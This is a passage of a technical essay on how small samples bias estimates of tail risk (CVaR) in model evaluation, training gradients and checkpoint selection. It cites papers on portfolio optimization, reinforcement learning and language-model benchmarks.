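The paper acknowledges that this condition is strong and fails for discrete losses or losses in two separate clusters. The condition also fails for long tails. The slope of the exponential distribution's quantile function is 100 at the worst 1% and 1,000 at the worst 0.1%, and it grows without limit.

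Their proof helps explain the bias. The true tail mean gives equal weight to all ranks above 1−α and none to the ranks below, so its weights have a sharp step. In a sample, the i-th largest of n draws has a random rank that follows a Beta(n−i+1, i) distribution. The average estimate is therefore also a weighted average of the quantile function, but its weights are a sum of these Beta densities. The paper calls this weighting a "soft step function" because it rises gradually around 1−α. Some of the weight falls on ranks below the cut-off, where losses are lower, and this lowers the average estimate.

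The share of the weight that falls below the cut-off is 37% when αn = 1 and about 12% when αn = 10. These figures equal the errors in the yes-or-no example, where the loss is a step at the cut-off and weight below it contributes nothing to the estimate. With 64 draws and α = 0.001, the share is about 94%.

### Exponential and Pareto losses

For exponential losses, the bias has an exact formula. The gap between the largest and second largest of n draws averages 1, the next gap averages 1/2, the one after that 1/3, and so on down to the smallest draw, which averages 1/n. Adding these up, the j-th largest draw averages 1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/n. The mean of the k largest draws then averages

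1 + H_n − H_k,

where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is the n-th harmonic number. The true tail mean is 1 + ln(1/α). The table gives average estimates for α = 0.01, along with the corresponding values for the Pareto distribution:

| Draws | Expected draws in the tail | Exponential (true value 5.61) | Pareto, ξ = 0.5 (true value 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 2.93 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 1 | 5.19 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5.56 | 19.8 |
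| 10,000 | 100 | 5.60 | 20.0 |

Once the tail contains about ten draws, the bias is small compared with the scatter. Hong and colleagues give the estimator's large-sample variance as the variance of (X−q)₊ divided by α²n, where q is the true tail quantile. For the exponential with 1,000 draws, the standard error is 0.45, about nine times the bias. Scatter is therefore the larger concern for a developer who measures one model once. The bias matters more in training, where scatter averages out.

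The variance formula requires losses with a finite second moment. The Pareto distribution with ξ = 0.5 doesn't have one, so the formula gives no standard error for it, even though the averages in the table look stable.

### When the estimate is the sample maximum

If αn is 1 or less, the estimated tail mean is simply the largest loss in the sample. The tail fraction no longer affects it, so 64 outputs give the same answer for the worst 1% as for the worst millionth:

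| | Exponential | Pareto, ξ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate from 64 draws, for all three α below | 4.74 | 14.2 |
| True tail mean, α = 0.01 | 5.61 | 20 |
| True tail mean, α = 0.001 | 7.91 | 63 |
| True tail mean, α = 0.000001 | 14.8 | 2,000 |

The maximum of a 64-draw sample is an unbiased estimate of the expected maximum of 64 draws, which is a legitimate quantity but not the tail mean. For heavy tails, even the average estimate makes the method look more accurate than it usually is. Half of all tests with 64 Pareto draws have a maximum below 9.6, and only 1.6% reach the true tail mean of 63 for α = 0.001.

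The usual standard error does not reflect this understatement. It is computed from how far the losses exceed the estimated quantile. When αn is below 1, the estimated quantile is also the sample maximum, so no loss exceeds it and the estimated standard error is zero. The normal approximation for counts likewise gives a standard error of zero after a test with no failures.

In *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, Troop, Godin and Yu (2021) extrapolate from a fitted tail at extreme levels instead of taking plain averages, because extreme observations are so scarce.

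When Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on images of digits and on ImageNet photos, the error from using small batches became negligible with as few as ten examples per batch. Their worst-case bound would not have predicted this, since it is uninformative when αn is below 9. But these experiments measured how well training worked, and a model can train well on an estimate whose value is wrong if the estimate's gradient still points in a useful direction.

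### Yes-or-no failures rarer than the tail fraction

For a yes-or-no failure with a rate p below α, the tail mean is p/α, as in the first section, so estimating it amounts to counting failures. With k failures in n samples, the estimate is k/(αn), capped at 1. If αn is large enough that the cap rarely applies, the bias almost disappears, leaving only the random variation in the failure count.

If p = 0.0001 and α = 0.001, the tail mean is 0.1. With 10,000 draws, the estimate is nearly unbiased. With only 64 draws, a single failure raises the estimate to its cap of 1. This happens in 0.64% of tests, and the estimate is 0 in the rest, so it averages 0.0064, about one-sixteenth of the true value.

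Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, prove a more general version. If outcomes worse than the best possible one have a total probability below α, then

tail mean = (ordinary mean − (1−α) × best possible loss)/α.

This matters for their main subject, how to spend a limited number of queries on a process with several steps, such as a language model that answers a question and then reviews its answer. They assume that a tester can restart the process from any situation and sample what happens next. Each situation g has an influence σ_g, which measures how much the randomness of one draw there affects the estimated tail mean. With n_g draws in each situation, the mean squared error is roughly the sum of σ_g²/n_g, so the best plan makes n_g proportional to σ_g. *Tail-influence sampling* estimates the influences from a small pilot sample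 and divides the remaining queries in proportion to them.

This method can save or waste many queries. In a test with ten situations, all equally common and with equally variable outcomes, it had 0.16 to 0.22 times the error of an even split when only one situation affected the tail. When all ten affected the tail equally, which makes an even split the best plan, its error was 4.3 to 5.4 times that of the even split. Discarding the pilot draws accounts for only a small part of that loss. A design that ran the same pilot but allocated the remaining draws by how often each situation occurs had 1.3 to 1.6 times the error of the even split, which suggests that most of the extra error came from allocating draws by noisy influence estimates.

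On CliffWalking, a standard navigation task with a large penalty for a wrong step, the method's mean squared error was 76% lower than with complete runs containing the same number of transitions, and 41% lower than when situations were sampled in proportion to how often they occur.

In the language-model experiments, models answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and then revised their answers, in up to six calls. The basic method did worse than an even split for two of the six models because small pilots missed rare but important outcomes. The researchers then averaged the influence-based shares with shares based on how often each situation occurs. This "anchored" version had less than a tenth of the even split's error for all six models.

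To see whether the gains really came from looking at the tail, they compared the anchored method with a version that used influence on the ordinary mean instead:

| Setting | Tail-based better | Mean-based better | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, scoring that punishes confident mistakes heavily | 23 | 0 | 1 |
| FinQA, numerical questions about financial reports | 0 | 15 | 1 |

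The formula for rare failures predicts the FinQA result. Errors there were often rarer than α, so the ideal allocations for the tail and the mean coincide. Influence on the mean is also easier to learn because it doesn't require estimating the quantile. Bourigault and colleagues recommend comparing the two allocations on the pilot data and using the tail-based one only if they differ by at least 0.21 in total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between shares). This rule picked the better or an equally good design in 141 of 148 comparisons.

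For failures of one in 10,000 or rarer, the study mostly supports the simpler choice. Its exam, navigation and inventory tests all covered the worst 10% of runs, and a pilot has a reasonable chance of including some of those. The theoretical guarantees hold for a fixed process as the budget grows, but not uniformly as the failures become rarer. A pilot of a few dozen draws will usually contain no such failure, so it provides no data for estimating where the failures start.

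### Confidence bounds for the tail mean

An estimate that tends to be too low needs an upper confidence bound more than anything else. Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, gave one for losses between known limits a and b. As Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, restate it, the true tail mean exceeds the sample's by more than

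(b−a)√(5 ln(3/δ)/(αn))

with probability at most δ. This requires losses with a continuous distribution, which excludes yes-or-no failures and whole-number scores.

Philip Thomas and Erik Learned-Miller removed that requirement in 2019. Pariente and Indelman put their upper bound into a form that is easier to read. Let ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). If ε is below α, then with probability at least 1−δ the true tail mean is at most

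(1 − ε/α) × (the sample's tail mean at α−ε) + (ε/α) × b.

If ε is α or more, the bound is b. With high probability, the sample's cumulative distribution is nowhere more than ε above the true one. The bound assumes the worst case within that limit, in which a fraction ε of all outcomes has the largest possible loss and the sample missed all of them.

These bounds need large samples. The table shows the number of draws for 95% confidence:

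| | α = 0.01 | α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Brown: margin smaller than the full range b−a | 2,050 | 20,500 |
| Brown: margin a tenth of the range | 205,000 | 2 million |
| Thomas and Learned-Miller: bound below b | 15,000 | 1.5 million |
| Thomas and Learned-Miller: weight on b a tenth | 1.5 million | 150 million |

The two bounds differ because the margin grows as 1/√α in Brown's bound and as 1/α in the later one. Neither is always better. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) describes the later bound as very sharp in practice, even though its margin grows faster as α shrinks.

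Much of the later bound's looseness at small α comes from using the same ε across the whole distribution. With 15,000 draws, ε is 1%, so the bound allows for the possibility that 1% of outcomes are as bad as possible and none of them appeared in the sample. But a sample of that size would almost certainly contain some of them. By the zero-failure limit, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.02% of outcomes are worse than the largest loss observed.

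For yes-or-no failures, we can get a much better bound by dividing any upper confidence limit for p by α, because the tail mean is p/α, or 1 if p is above α. After 3,000 trials with no failures, the upper limit on p is one in 1,000, so for α = 0.01 the limit on the tail mean is 0.1. The Thomas and Learned-Miller bound for the same data is 1, which is uninformative because the tail mean can't exceed 1.

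Both general bounds depend on knowing the largest possible loss, b. The 2019 paper mistakenly stated that its upper bound did not depend on b. Thomas (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, corrects this to say that the bound does not depend on the smallest possible loss. Any upper bound needs some assumption about the largest losses, because any sample of a million uses is consistent with a loss that occurs once in a hundred million uses and is large enough to dominate the tail mean. If a judge scores harm from 0 to 10, b is 10 by construction. If the loss is measured in money or injuries, there may be no credible value for b, or only one so large that the bound is useless.

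For unbounded losses, other assumptions must replace b. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) gives bounds for the ordinary estimator when tails are light. For heavy tails, it assumes a limit on some moment of the distribution and uses an estimator that truncates large losses. Troop and colleagues object that bounds of this kind depend on constants that a tester usually doesn't know. Intervals based on the large-sample variance avoid such constants but require that variance to be finite, and it is infinite for a Pareto tail with ξ = 0.5 or more.

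## How the bias enters the gradient

Small samples make tail estimates too low on average, and in training this bias enters the gradient at every step.

### The gradient of a tail mean

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the gradient for the case where the parameters θ set the probabilities of outcomes, as a language model's weights do. They worked with rewards, so the version here is converted to losses. Let f(x; θ) be the probability density of the loss and q its tail quantile. The tail mean is

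T = (1/α) ∫ x f(x; θ) dx, with the integral running from q upward.

Changing θ changes the density inside the tail and also moves the tail's lower edge q. Differentiating gives one term for each effect:

∇T = (1/α) [ ∫ x ∇f dx − q f(q) ∇q ].

The second term contains ∇q, which is hard to estimate. But the tail always holds exactly a fraction α of outcomes, so the integral of f from q upward never changes, and its derivative is zero:

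∫ ∇f dx − f(q) ∇q = 0.

We can therefore replace f(q) ∇q by ∫ ∇f dx, which leaves

∇T = (1/α) ∫ (x − q) ∇f dx.

Writing ∇f as f ∇log f, as in the score-function estimator, turns this into an average over the tail:

∇T = E[(X − q) ∇log f(X; θ) | X ≥ q].

The density of the loss is rarely known, but Tamar and colleagues prove that the probability of the whole outcome can replace it. For a language model, the outcome is the output. For an agent acting in an environment, only the agent's own choices contribute to the gradient, because the environment's probabilities do not depend on θ. The proof assumes that the loss is bounded and has a continuous distribution.

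### Why the quantile has to be subtracted

Applying the ordinary score-function estimator to only the worst outputs in each batch gives the wrong gradient, however large the batch is. For an ordinary mean, subtracting a baseline is optional because ∇log P averages to zero over all outcomes. Over the tail alone, the baseline matters because ∇log P averages to 1/α times the rate at which a change in θ moves probability past the fixed level q, rather than to zero.

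Adding 100 to every loss raises the tail mean by 100 for every θ, so the gradient of the tail mean doesn't change. X − q doesn't change either. If we don't subtract q, the gradient estimate changes by 100 times the average of ∇log P over the tail, so it depends on where we put the zero of the loss scale. Subtracting the mean loss, the usual baseline, works only if the mean equals the quantile q.

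Tamar and colleagues illustrate the error using a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, and set α = 0.5. Raising θ shifts all losses equally, so the true gradient is 1. Applied to losses, the shortcut converges to 1 + 0.8θ. This equals 9 at θ = 10 and −0.6 at θ = −2, where the negative sign would send the optimizer in the wrong direction.

In practice q comes from the same batch as the losses, which makes even the correct formula biased. Tamar and colleagues prove that the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n if the density at the quantile is positive and some smoothness conditions hold. One term of the bound in their proof is proportional to 1/(f√(αn)), where f is the density at the quantile, so the guarantee is weak when the tail holds few samples. Their convergence proof also needs batches that keep growing. With a step size of 1/i at step i, a batch of (log i)⁴ samples is enough,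 or about 2,300 at step 1,000.

Small batches cause a further problem. The algorithm takes the αn-th largest loss as the quantile, so that sample's loss minus the quantile is zero and it contributes nothing. If αn is 1 or less, the estimated quantile is the largest loss in the batch. The estimate is then exactly zero in every batch, and the parameters never move. Subtracting the next loss down, the (αn+1)-th largest, avoids this. The table shows average gradients for exponential losses with scale θ and α = 0.01, where the true gradient is 5.61:

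| Draws | Expected draws in the tail | Subtracting the αn-th largest | Subtracting the next one down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 5.19 |
| 200 | 2 | 2.94 | 5.38 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5.09 | 5.56 |

In their main experiment, Tamar and colleagues trained a Tetris player on the worst 5% of 1,000 games per step, so the tail contained 50 games. The player did better in its worst games but had a somewhat lower average score. A second experiment used the worst 1% of 200 games, so the tail contained two games, and only one of them could contribute to the gradient. In that experiment, oversampling bad games made training converge more than twice as fast.

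### Differentiable losses, and the gradient of a quantile

Sometimes the parameters change the losses and leave the probabilities alone. A classifier trained on a fixed set of images is an example, since its parameters affect the loss on each image but not how often the image comes up. Cakmak, Wu and Zhou (2020), in *Solving Bayesian Risk Optimization via Nested Stochastic Gradient Estimation*, credit Hong and Liu (2009) with the tail-mean gradient for this case. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives it quickly. At the best threshold η, a small change in η has no effect on the expression, so we can hold η at q and differentiate the rest:

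∇T = E[∇X | X ≥ q].

This is the average loss gradient over the worst fraction α of outcomes. The quantile only determines which samples are included. It isn't subtracted, because adding a constant to every loss doesn't change ∇X.

The gradient of the quantile itself is harder to estimate. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*, obtain it by solving the equation for the constant tail probability:

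∇q = (1/f(q)) ∫ ∇f dx, again from q upward.

The integral is the gradient of the probability of exceeding a fixed level, which the score-function method can estimate. Dividing by the density at q is harder. Almost no sample falls exactly on q, so we have to count samples in a window around it, and a narrow window is nearly empty. For exponential losses with mean 1 and α = 0.001, a window of width 0.2 contains one draw in 5,000. Widening the window captures more samples but blurs the density.

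The tail mean avoids this division because it averages all the quantiles beyond q. Averaging ∇q over those ranks weights each point by its density, which cancels the 1/f. Luo and colleagues use the same cancellation for the Gini deviation (half the average absolute difference between two draws) and get an unbiased gradient from a single set of samples. For the average distance from the median, which requires estimating a single quantile, they prove the same 1/√n bias bound as Tamar and colleagues.

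### What small batches minimize

Let T̂ be the tail mean of one batch of n samples, and let T̄ be its average over all possible batches. Levy and colleagues call T̄ the surrogate objective. The average of ∇T̂ over all possible batches equals ∇T̄, so ∇T̂ is an unbiased estimate of ∇T̄ but generally a biased estimate of ∇T.

This holds directly for differentiable losses. If the parameters set the probabilities, the unbiased estimate is T̂ times the sum of ∇log P over all n samples. We can reduce its variance by giving each sample its own baseline, the tail mean of the other samples. When αn is a whole number, removing one of the worst αn samples brings the next-worst sample into the tail, so the removed sample's weight becomes its loss minus that next loss, divided by αn. This is the estimator in the last column of the table, and its averages are exact gradients of the surrogate.

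The surrogate puts less weight on extreme losses than the tail mean does. When αn is at most 1, it is the expected maximum of n draws, which for n = 1 is the ordinary mean. For exponential losses with scale θ, α = 0.001 and batches of 64, the correct gradient for the worst 0.1% of outcomes is 7.91, but the average gradient is 4.74, which would be correct for the worst 2.4%.

The bias does little harm when there is a single scale parameter. The gradient still has the right sign, so its smaller size has the same effect as a smaller step. The bias is much more harmful when training has to trade one kind of loss against another.

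### When the wrong option wins

Suppose a model can handle a task in two ways. Option A causes a loss of 100 with probability 0.001 and otherwise no loss. Option B always causes a loss of 10. At α = 0.001 their tail means are 100 and 10, so B is far better by the measure the developer chose.

A batch of 64 draws from A contains a failure 6.2% of the time. Its tail mean is 100 in those batches and 0 in the others, so A scores 6.2 on average. B scores 10 every time, so the surrogate wrongly ranks A as better. Batches need at least 106 draws for the ranking to be correct. If A's failure rate and α were both one in a million, they would need about 105,000.

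More training steps don't help, because the surrogate itself ranks A first. The bias is −94 for A and zero for B. In general, small batches favor options with rare, severe losses over those with frequent, moderate ones.

The outcome of gradient training also depends on where it starts. Suppose a model picks A with probability w and B otherwise. The true tail mean is 10 + 90w, so training should always lower w. With batches of 64, however, the surrogate rises with w until about w = 0.93 and then falls to 6.2 at w = 1. Training therefore lowers w if it starts at 0.5, but raises it toward 1 if it starts at 0.95. A single B in the batch makes the maximum loss at least 10, so near w = 1, eliminating the last few Bs lowers the typical maximum from 10 to 0.

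### How many samples carry signal

Even an unbiased gradient would be very noisy here, because only about αn of the samples contribute to it. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, analyze this noise using the *relative variance*, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. If only a share u of samples contributes to a gradient estimate, its relative variance with n samples is

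R/(un) − 1/n,

where R is at least 1 and grows as the contributing samples differ more from each other. For counting failures, u is the failure probability p. For the tail mean, u is α, even if we know the quantile exactly. With α = 0.001 and n = 64, the relative variance is at least 15.6, so the noise is about four times as large as the gradient. Getting the noise down to the size of the gradient takes about 1,000 samples in the best case, and getting it down to a tenth takes about 100,000.

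A batch without a failure contains no information about what makes failures more or less likely. With a graded loss, its gradient still isn't zero, because some harmless outcome is the worst in the batch. For a failure as rare as A's, about 94% of batches of 64 would train the model on the worst harmless outcome in the batch.

Tangri and Calliess avoid the small tail sample by using statistics to which ordinary runs contribute too. Their method, Canary, trains a policy to earn reward while keeping the probability that a run's total cost C exceeds a limit ℓ below α. It relies on Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

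P(C ≥ μ + λ) ≤ σ²/(σ² + λ²) for any λ > 0.

Setting λ = ℓ − μ and requiring the right-hand side to be at most α gives the condition

μ + σ√(1/α − 1) ≤ ℓ.

Every run with a nonzero cost helps estimate μ and σ. Under the paper's assumptions, the relative variance therefore stays bounded as α shrinks if most runs have a nonzero cost.

The experiments used α = 0.02, three simulated tasks and 30 training runs per method. A run counted as safe if its average violation rate in the second half of training was at most 2%. The table gives the share of safe runs, followed by the average reward:

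| Task | Canary | CPO, counting violations | CVaR-CPO, limiting the tail mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt, a walking robot with a limited battery | 100%; 81 | 0%; 203 | 0%; 123 |
| PointGoal, navigation around hazards | 87%; 4.0 | 0%; 12.1 | 87%; 6.4 |
| IcyLake, a grid with slippery tiles | 87%; 0.67 | 7%; 0.96 | 53%; 0.93 |

On EcoAnt, the tail-mean method had a violation rate of 3.8%. Keeping the tail mean under the limit should have guaranteed a rate of at most 2%, because the tail mean is never below the tail quantile. Tail estimates that run low would produce this excess, but errors in the method's learned model of costs could too.

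Canary's safety reduces its reward, and the reduction grows quickly as α shrinks. The limit has to be 7 standard deviations above the mean cost at α = 0.02, 32 at 0.001, and 1,000 at one in a million. Even at 0.02, none of the EcoAnt or PointGoal runs met the condition. In the median run, the limit was 6.1 standard deviations above the mean on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, and the violation rates stayed low because the inequality is conservative. Assuming normally distributed costs would make the condition much looser, but it would have understated the actual violation rates by factors of two million and 30,000.

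Canary also doesn't help with yes-or-no failures, because most runs have a cost of zero and the share that contributes is p again. For option A, 94% of batches of 64 have a sample variance of zero. Adding a small ordinary cost to every run wouldn't fix this, because the variance would still come mostly from the rare failures. The method suits failures that are extreme cases of a cost that also varies in ordinary runs, such as battery use.

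### Removing the bias

The bias comes from fitting the threshold to each batch, so one remedy is to train η as a parameter along with θ. Each step then uses a plain average with η held fixed, which gives an unbiased gradient for any batch size. But η is hard to learn. With one draw per step and α = 0.001, η moves down by one unit whenever the loss is below it and up by 999 units whenever the loss is above it. Levy and colleagues tested this method on digit recognition with batches of 500 and α from 0.02 down to 0.0002. The method matched ordinary batch training at the largest α but did increasingly worse by comparison as α shrank. In the worst case, the computation it needs grows as 1/α², compared with 1/α for the best methods.

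*Multilevel Monte Carlo* keeps the batch thresholds but corrects for the batch size. Levy and colleagues adapted a version by Blanchet and Glynn. With a base batch of 64, it works as follows:

1. Draw 64 samples and compute their tail-mean gradient.
2. Pick a level at random: level 1 with probability 1/2, level 2 with 1/4, and levels 3 and 4 with 1/8 each.
3. Extend the batch to 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 samples, depending on the level. Compute the gradient for the whole batch and subtract the average of the gradients for its two halves. On average, this difference is the change in the surrogate's gradient when the batch size doubles to that level.
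4. Divide the difference by the probability of the level, and add the result to the gradient from step 1.

Dividing by the probability makes each level count exactly once on average. On average, the sum is the gradient for batches of 64, plus the change from 64 to 128, from 128 to 256, and so on, which adds up to the gradient for batches of 1,024. The method uses 320 samples on average. It removes the difference between batches of 64 and batches of 1,024, but any bias at 1,024 remains.

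The same steps work for the tail mean's value, so we can apply them to options A and B. A's average score rises from 6.2 to 63 while B's stays at 10, which puts the averages in the right order. But the correction replaces the bias with rare, very large values. More than three-quarters of the estimates for A are still 0, and the rest average about 280.

Levy and colleagues' bound on the average squared size of the multilevel gradient shows the same problem. The bound is proportional to 1 + log(n/n₀)/(αn₀), where n₀ is the base batch size and n is the largest batch size. The second term is small only if the base batch already contains several samples from the tail.

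### Why batches of ten were enough for images

In Levy and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers, the bias did much less damage than in the example with A and B. The classifiers used features from existing neural networks. One task had 60,000 handwritten digits mixed with 600 typed ones, and the other had 1.2 million ImageNet photos. The researchers compared small batches with a full-batch method, which processes every training example before each step.

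For the tail mean and two related objectives, small batches needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient evaluations to get within 2% of the best training objective. With the tail mean, training on the digits took 115 passes through the data instead of 1,035, and training on ImageNet took 9 instead of 245.

Batches of ten were not always large enough, and according to the paper's appendix, a batch size of 50 guarantees a negligible bias. On ImageNet, with α = 0.1, training on the tail mean with batches of ten came within 2% of the best objective but needed about twice as many passes as with batches of 50 to 5,000. On the digits, with α = 0.02, batches of ten gave results closer to those of training on the ordinary average loss. This would be expected from the surrogate objective, since such a batch contains 0.2 tail examples on average.

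They then considered two explanations for the success of small batches. The surrogate could be close to the true tail mean, or the two could differ a lot but have similar minimizers. Measurements on the trained models ruled out the first, since the bias was large for small batches and mostly shrank as 1/n. They tentatively suggested that the minimizers were similar because the bias was nearly the same for all parameter values. A constant bias has a gradient of zero, so it doesn't affect training. In the example with A and B, by contrast, the bias differs by 94 between the options.

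The multilevel method with a base batch of ten removed the bias but was slower because of its variance. For one of the related objectives, it did not get within 2% of the best value in 30 passes for ImageNet or 300 for the digits, whereas ordinary batches of 50 did so in 5 and 107 passes. Levy and colleagues conclude that ordinary batches with a well-chosen size and learning rate are better in practice.

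These results don't carry over to failures of one in 10,000 or rarer. With α = 0.1, a batch of ten contains one tail example on average, and the tail of the ImageNet training set has 120,000 photos, which training revisits on every pass. With α at one in a million, about one batch in 100,000 of the same size would contain a tail outcome. The classifiers' losses also varied by degree, so training on a moderately hard photo could help the model with harder ones. A harmless answer to an ordinary question may have nothing in common with the one answer in a million that helps someone make a poison.

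Better debiasing can't remove this dependence on α. Levy and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that learns only from plain random draws needs a number of draws proportional to 1/α to reach a given accuracy. Going from the worst 10% of outcomes to the worst millionth multiplies that number by 100,000.

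## Choosing a model on the sample that measures it

A developer who never trains on a tail estimate may still use one to choose between checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), prompts or training recipes. The chosen candidate's estimated failure rate will then tend to be too low, even if every candidate's estimate was unbiased before the choice.

Write R_j for the true risk of candidate j and R̂_j for its score on a sample. The lowest score can't be higher than the score of any particular candidate, so

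E[min over j of R̂_j] ≤ min over j of E[R̂_j] = min over j of R_j.

The equality holds when the scores are unbiased. The chosen candidate's true risk is at least the lowest true risk among the candidates, so on average its score is lower than its true risk.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three options have the same true value, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the values are restated as losses, the lowest of the three estimates is on average 0.85 below the true loss. With 20 options, the average gap is 1.87.

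The curse weakens when the options really differ, because luck then decides the choice less often. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to the paper, give figures for three options with equal gaps between their true values. If the gap is one standard deviation, the expected error is 0.54 and the choice is right 73% of the time. If it is three, the error is 0.07 and the choice is right 98% of the time. (The original paper gave 0.22 for a gap of one, because of a mistake in the simulation.)

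The same inequality applies to *sample average approximation*, the standard method, which replaces an unknown expected loss with a sample average and minimizes that average. The bias shrinks as the sample grows, but *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021) finds that it often shrinks slowly and can still matter in large samples.

This effect appears in language-model benchmarks. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined a leaderboard of 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. Two entries tied for the lead at 79.2%, and the researchers estimate that luck accounts for 0.9 points of that score. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

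Reusing a small test makes the problem worse. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite whenever it scored better on a fixed set of questions. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

### Twenty checkpoints and no failures

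When failures are rare, the selected model's measured failure rate is often exactly zero. Suppose that 20 checkpoints each have a true failure rate of one in 1,000, and a developer tests each on its own random sample of 1,000 prompts. Each checkpoint has a 37% chance of showing no failures, so on average about seven of the 20 will show none. The chance that at least one shows none is 99.99%, so a developer who picks the checkpoint with the fewest failures will almost always report a rate of zero, even though the true rate is one in 1,000 for every checkpoint.

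The usual upper limit after a test with no failures is 3/n, or 0.3% here. That happens to be above the true rate, but the limit no longer has 95% confidence. If every checkpoint failed just over 0.3% of the time, each would have about a 5% chance of showing no failures in its test, and the chance that at least one of the 20 showed none would be about 64%.

To restore the guarantee, we can allow each checkpoint only a 0.05/20 chance of misleading us. The limit becomes −ln(0.0025)/n, or about 6/n, which is 0.6% for 1,000 prompts. With K candidates it is roughly

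(3 + ln K)/n,

so even 1,000 candidates raise it only to 9.9/n. This is the *Bonferroni correction*. It remains valid if the checkpoints share prompts or tend to fail together, although it is then wider than necessary. Twenty identical checkpoints tested on the same prompts amount to a single look.

K has to include every candidate the developer could have chosen based on the results, including abandoned ones. This makes the correction practical for a shortlist but useless for prompts the developer also trained on. A training run that can set a million yes-or-no parameters has 2^1,000,000 possible models, which adds about 693,000 to the 3 in the formula.

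Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy is to combine each score with a prior distribution for the true values and pick the candidate with the best posterior mean. The prior can be estimated using the results from the rejected checkpoints. The 20 checkpoints produce about 20 failures in 20,000 trials in total, and the counts vary about as much as they would by chance if all the true rates were equal. With a prior fitted to these counts, the winner's estimated failure rate would be close to one in 1,000 rather than zero. This works only if the candidates are similar, and a checkpoint from a new training method may have little in common with the rest.

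The choice itself can still be good. If half the checkpoints fail once in 1,000 uses and half once in 10,000, a checkpoint picked at random from those with clean records is one of the safer ones about 71% of the time, compared with 50% without a test. The essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes a related argument about tests for misaligned models. Drawing new models until one passes does not change the probability that a passing model is aligned, whereas training against the test can make the test uninformative.

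### Tail means combine two biases

When the score is a tail mean, the equality in the earlier formula becomes a second inequality, because each candidate's estimate is already too low on average:

E[min over j of T̂_j] ≤ min over j of E[T̂_j] ≤ min over j of T_j.

Both biases come from minimizing over the same data. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula minimizes over the threshold η, and the developer then minimizes over candidate checkpoints. The table shows average estimates of the tail mean for checkpoints with exponentially distributed losses of mean 1, each tested on its own sample. The tail fraction α is 0.01 and the true tail mean is 5.61.

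| Draws per checkpoint | One checkpoint | Lowest of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.19 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.56 | 4.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.60 | 5.3 |

With 1,000 draws, choosing the lowest of 20 adds about 0.75 to a bias of 0.05. As the sample size n grows, the selection error shrinks as 1/√n, more slowly than the original bias, which shrinks as 1/n.

Rescoring the winner on fresh draws removes only the selection error, so the average returns to the value in the middle column, which is still too low. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) addresses the same problem for entropic risk, another measure that is sensitive to the tail. Cross-validation can give a biased estimate there too, so the paper applies a separate correction.

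### Evidence from portfolio choice

In *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization* (2009), Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn measured these errors in simulated markets, where they could calculate any portfolio's true tail mean. A journal version, *Conditional value-at-risk in portfolio optimization*, followed in 2011.

They simulated monthly returns on five stock indices in three kinds of market. One had normally distributed returns with parameters taken from 299 months of real data. The others added a 5% chance each month of a crash that hit all five indices at once, with either an exponential tail or a power-law tail (ξ = 0.4). An investor who saw 50, 200 or 400 months of returns chose the portfolio with the lowest estimated tail mean for the worst 1% of months. The researchers repeated this 50 times for each setting. The table gives the range of results as a percentage of the money invested:

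| Market | Months of data | Estimated tail mean | True tail mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 | 1.7 to 3.8 | 4.7 to 7.2 |
| Normal | 400 | 3.8 to 5.0 | 4.6 to 5.6 |
| Exponential crashes | 50 | 1.9 to 47 | 22 to 111 |
| Exponential crashes | 400 | 12 to 34 | 22 to 29 |
| Power-law crashes | 50 | 2.6 to 6.9 | 10.4 to 27.6 |
| Power-law crashes | 400 | 5.6 to 9.5 | 9.9 to 11.8 |

(Losses can exceed 100% because the portfolios could include short positions, which are bets on a falling price.)

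When crashes followed a power law, even the highest estimate from 400 months of data was below the lowest true value. A 50-month sample contains half a tail month on average, so its estimate is the loss in its worst month.

Lim and colleagues separated the two biases by also estimating the tail means of random portfolios in the normal market. Those estimates were only slightly too low, but the estimates for optimized portfolios were generally much further below the true values. Most of the error therefore came from choosing the portfolio on the same data used to estimate its tail mean.

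Estimation error also made the choices worse. In the normal market with 50 months of data, an investor who minimized the variance got a true tail mean of 4.7% to 5.6%, compared with 4.7% to 7.2% for one who minimized the estimated tail mean. With power-law crashes and 400 months of data, minimizing the estimated tail mean did better, giving 9.9% to 11.8% compared with 9.8% to 15.8% for minimizing the variance. Those 400 months contained about four tail months, enough to improve the choice but not to estimate the tail mean accurately.

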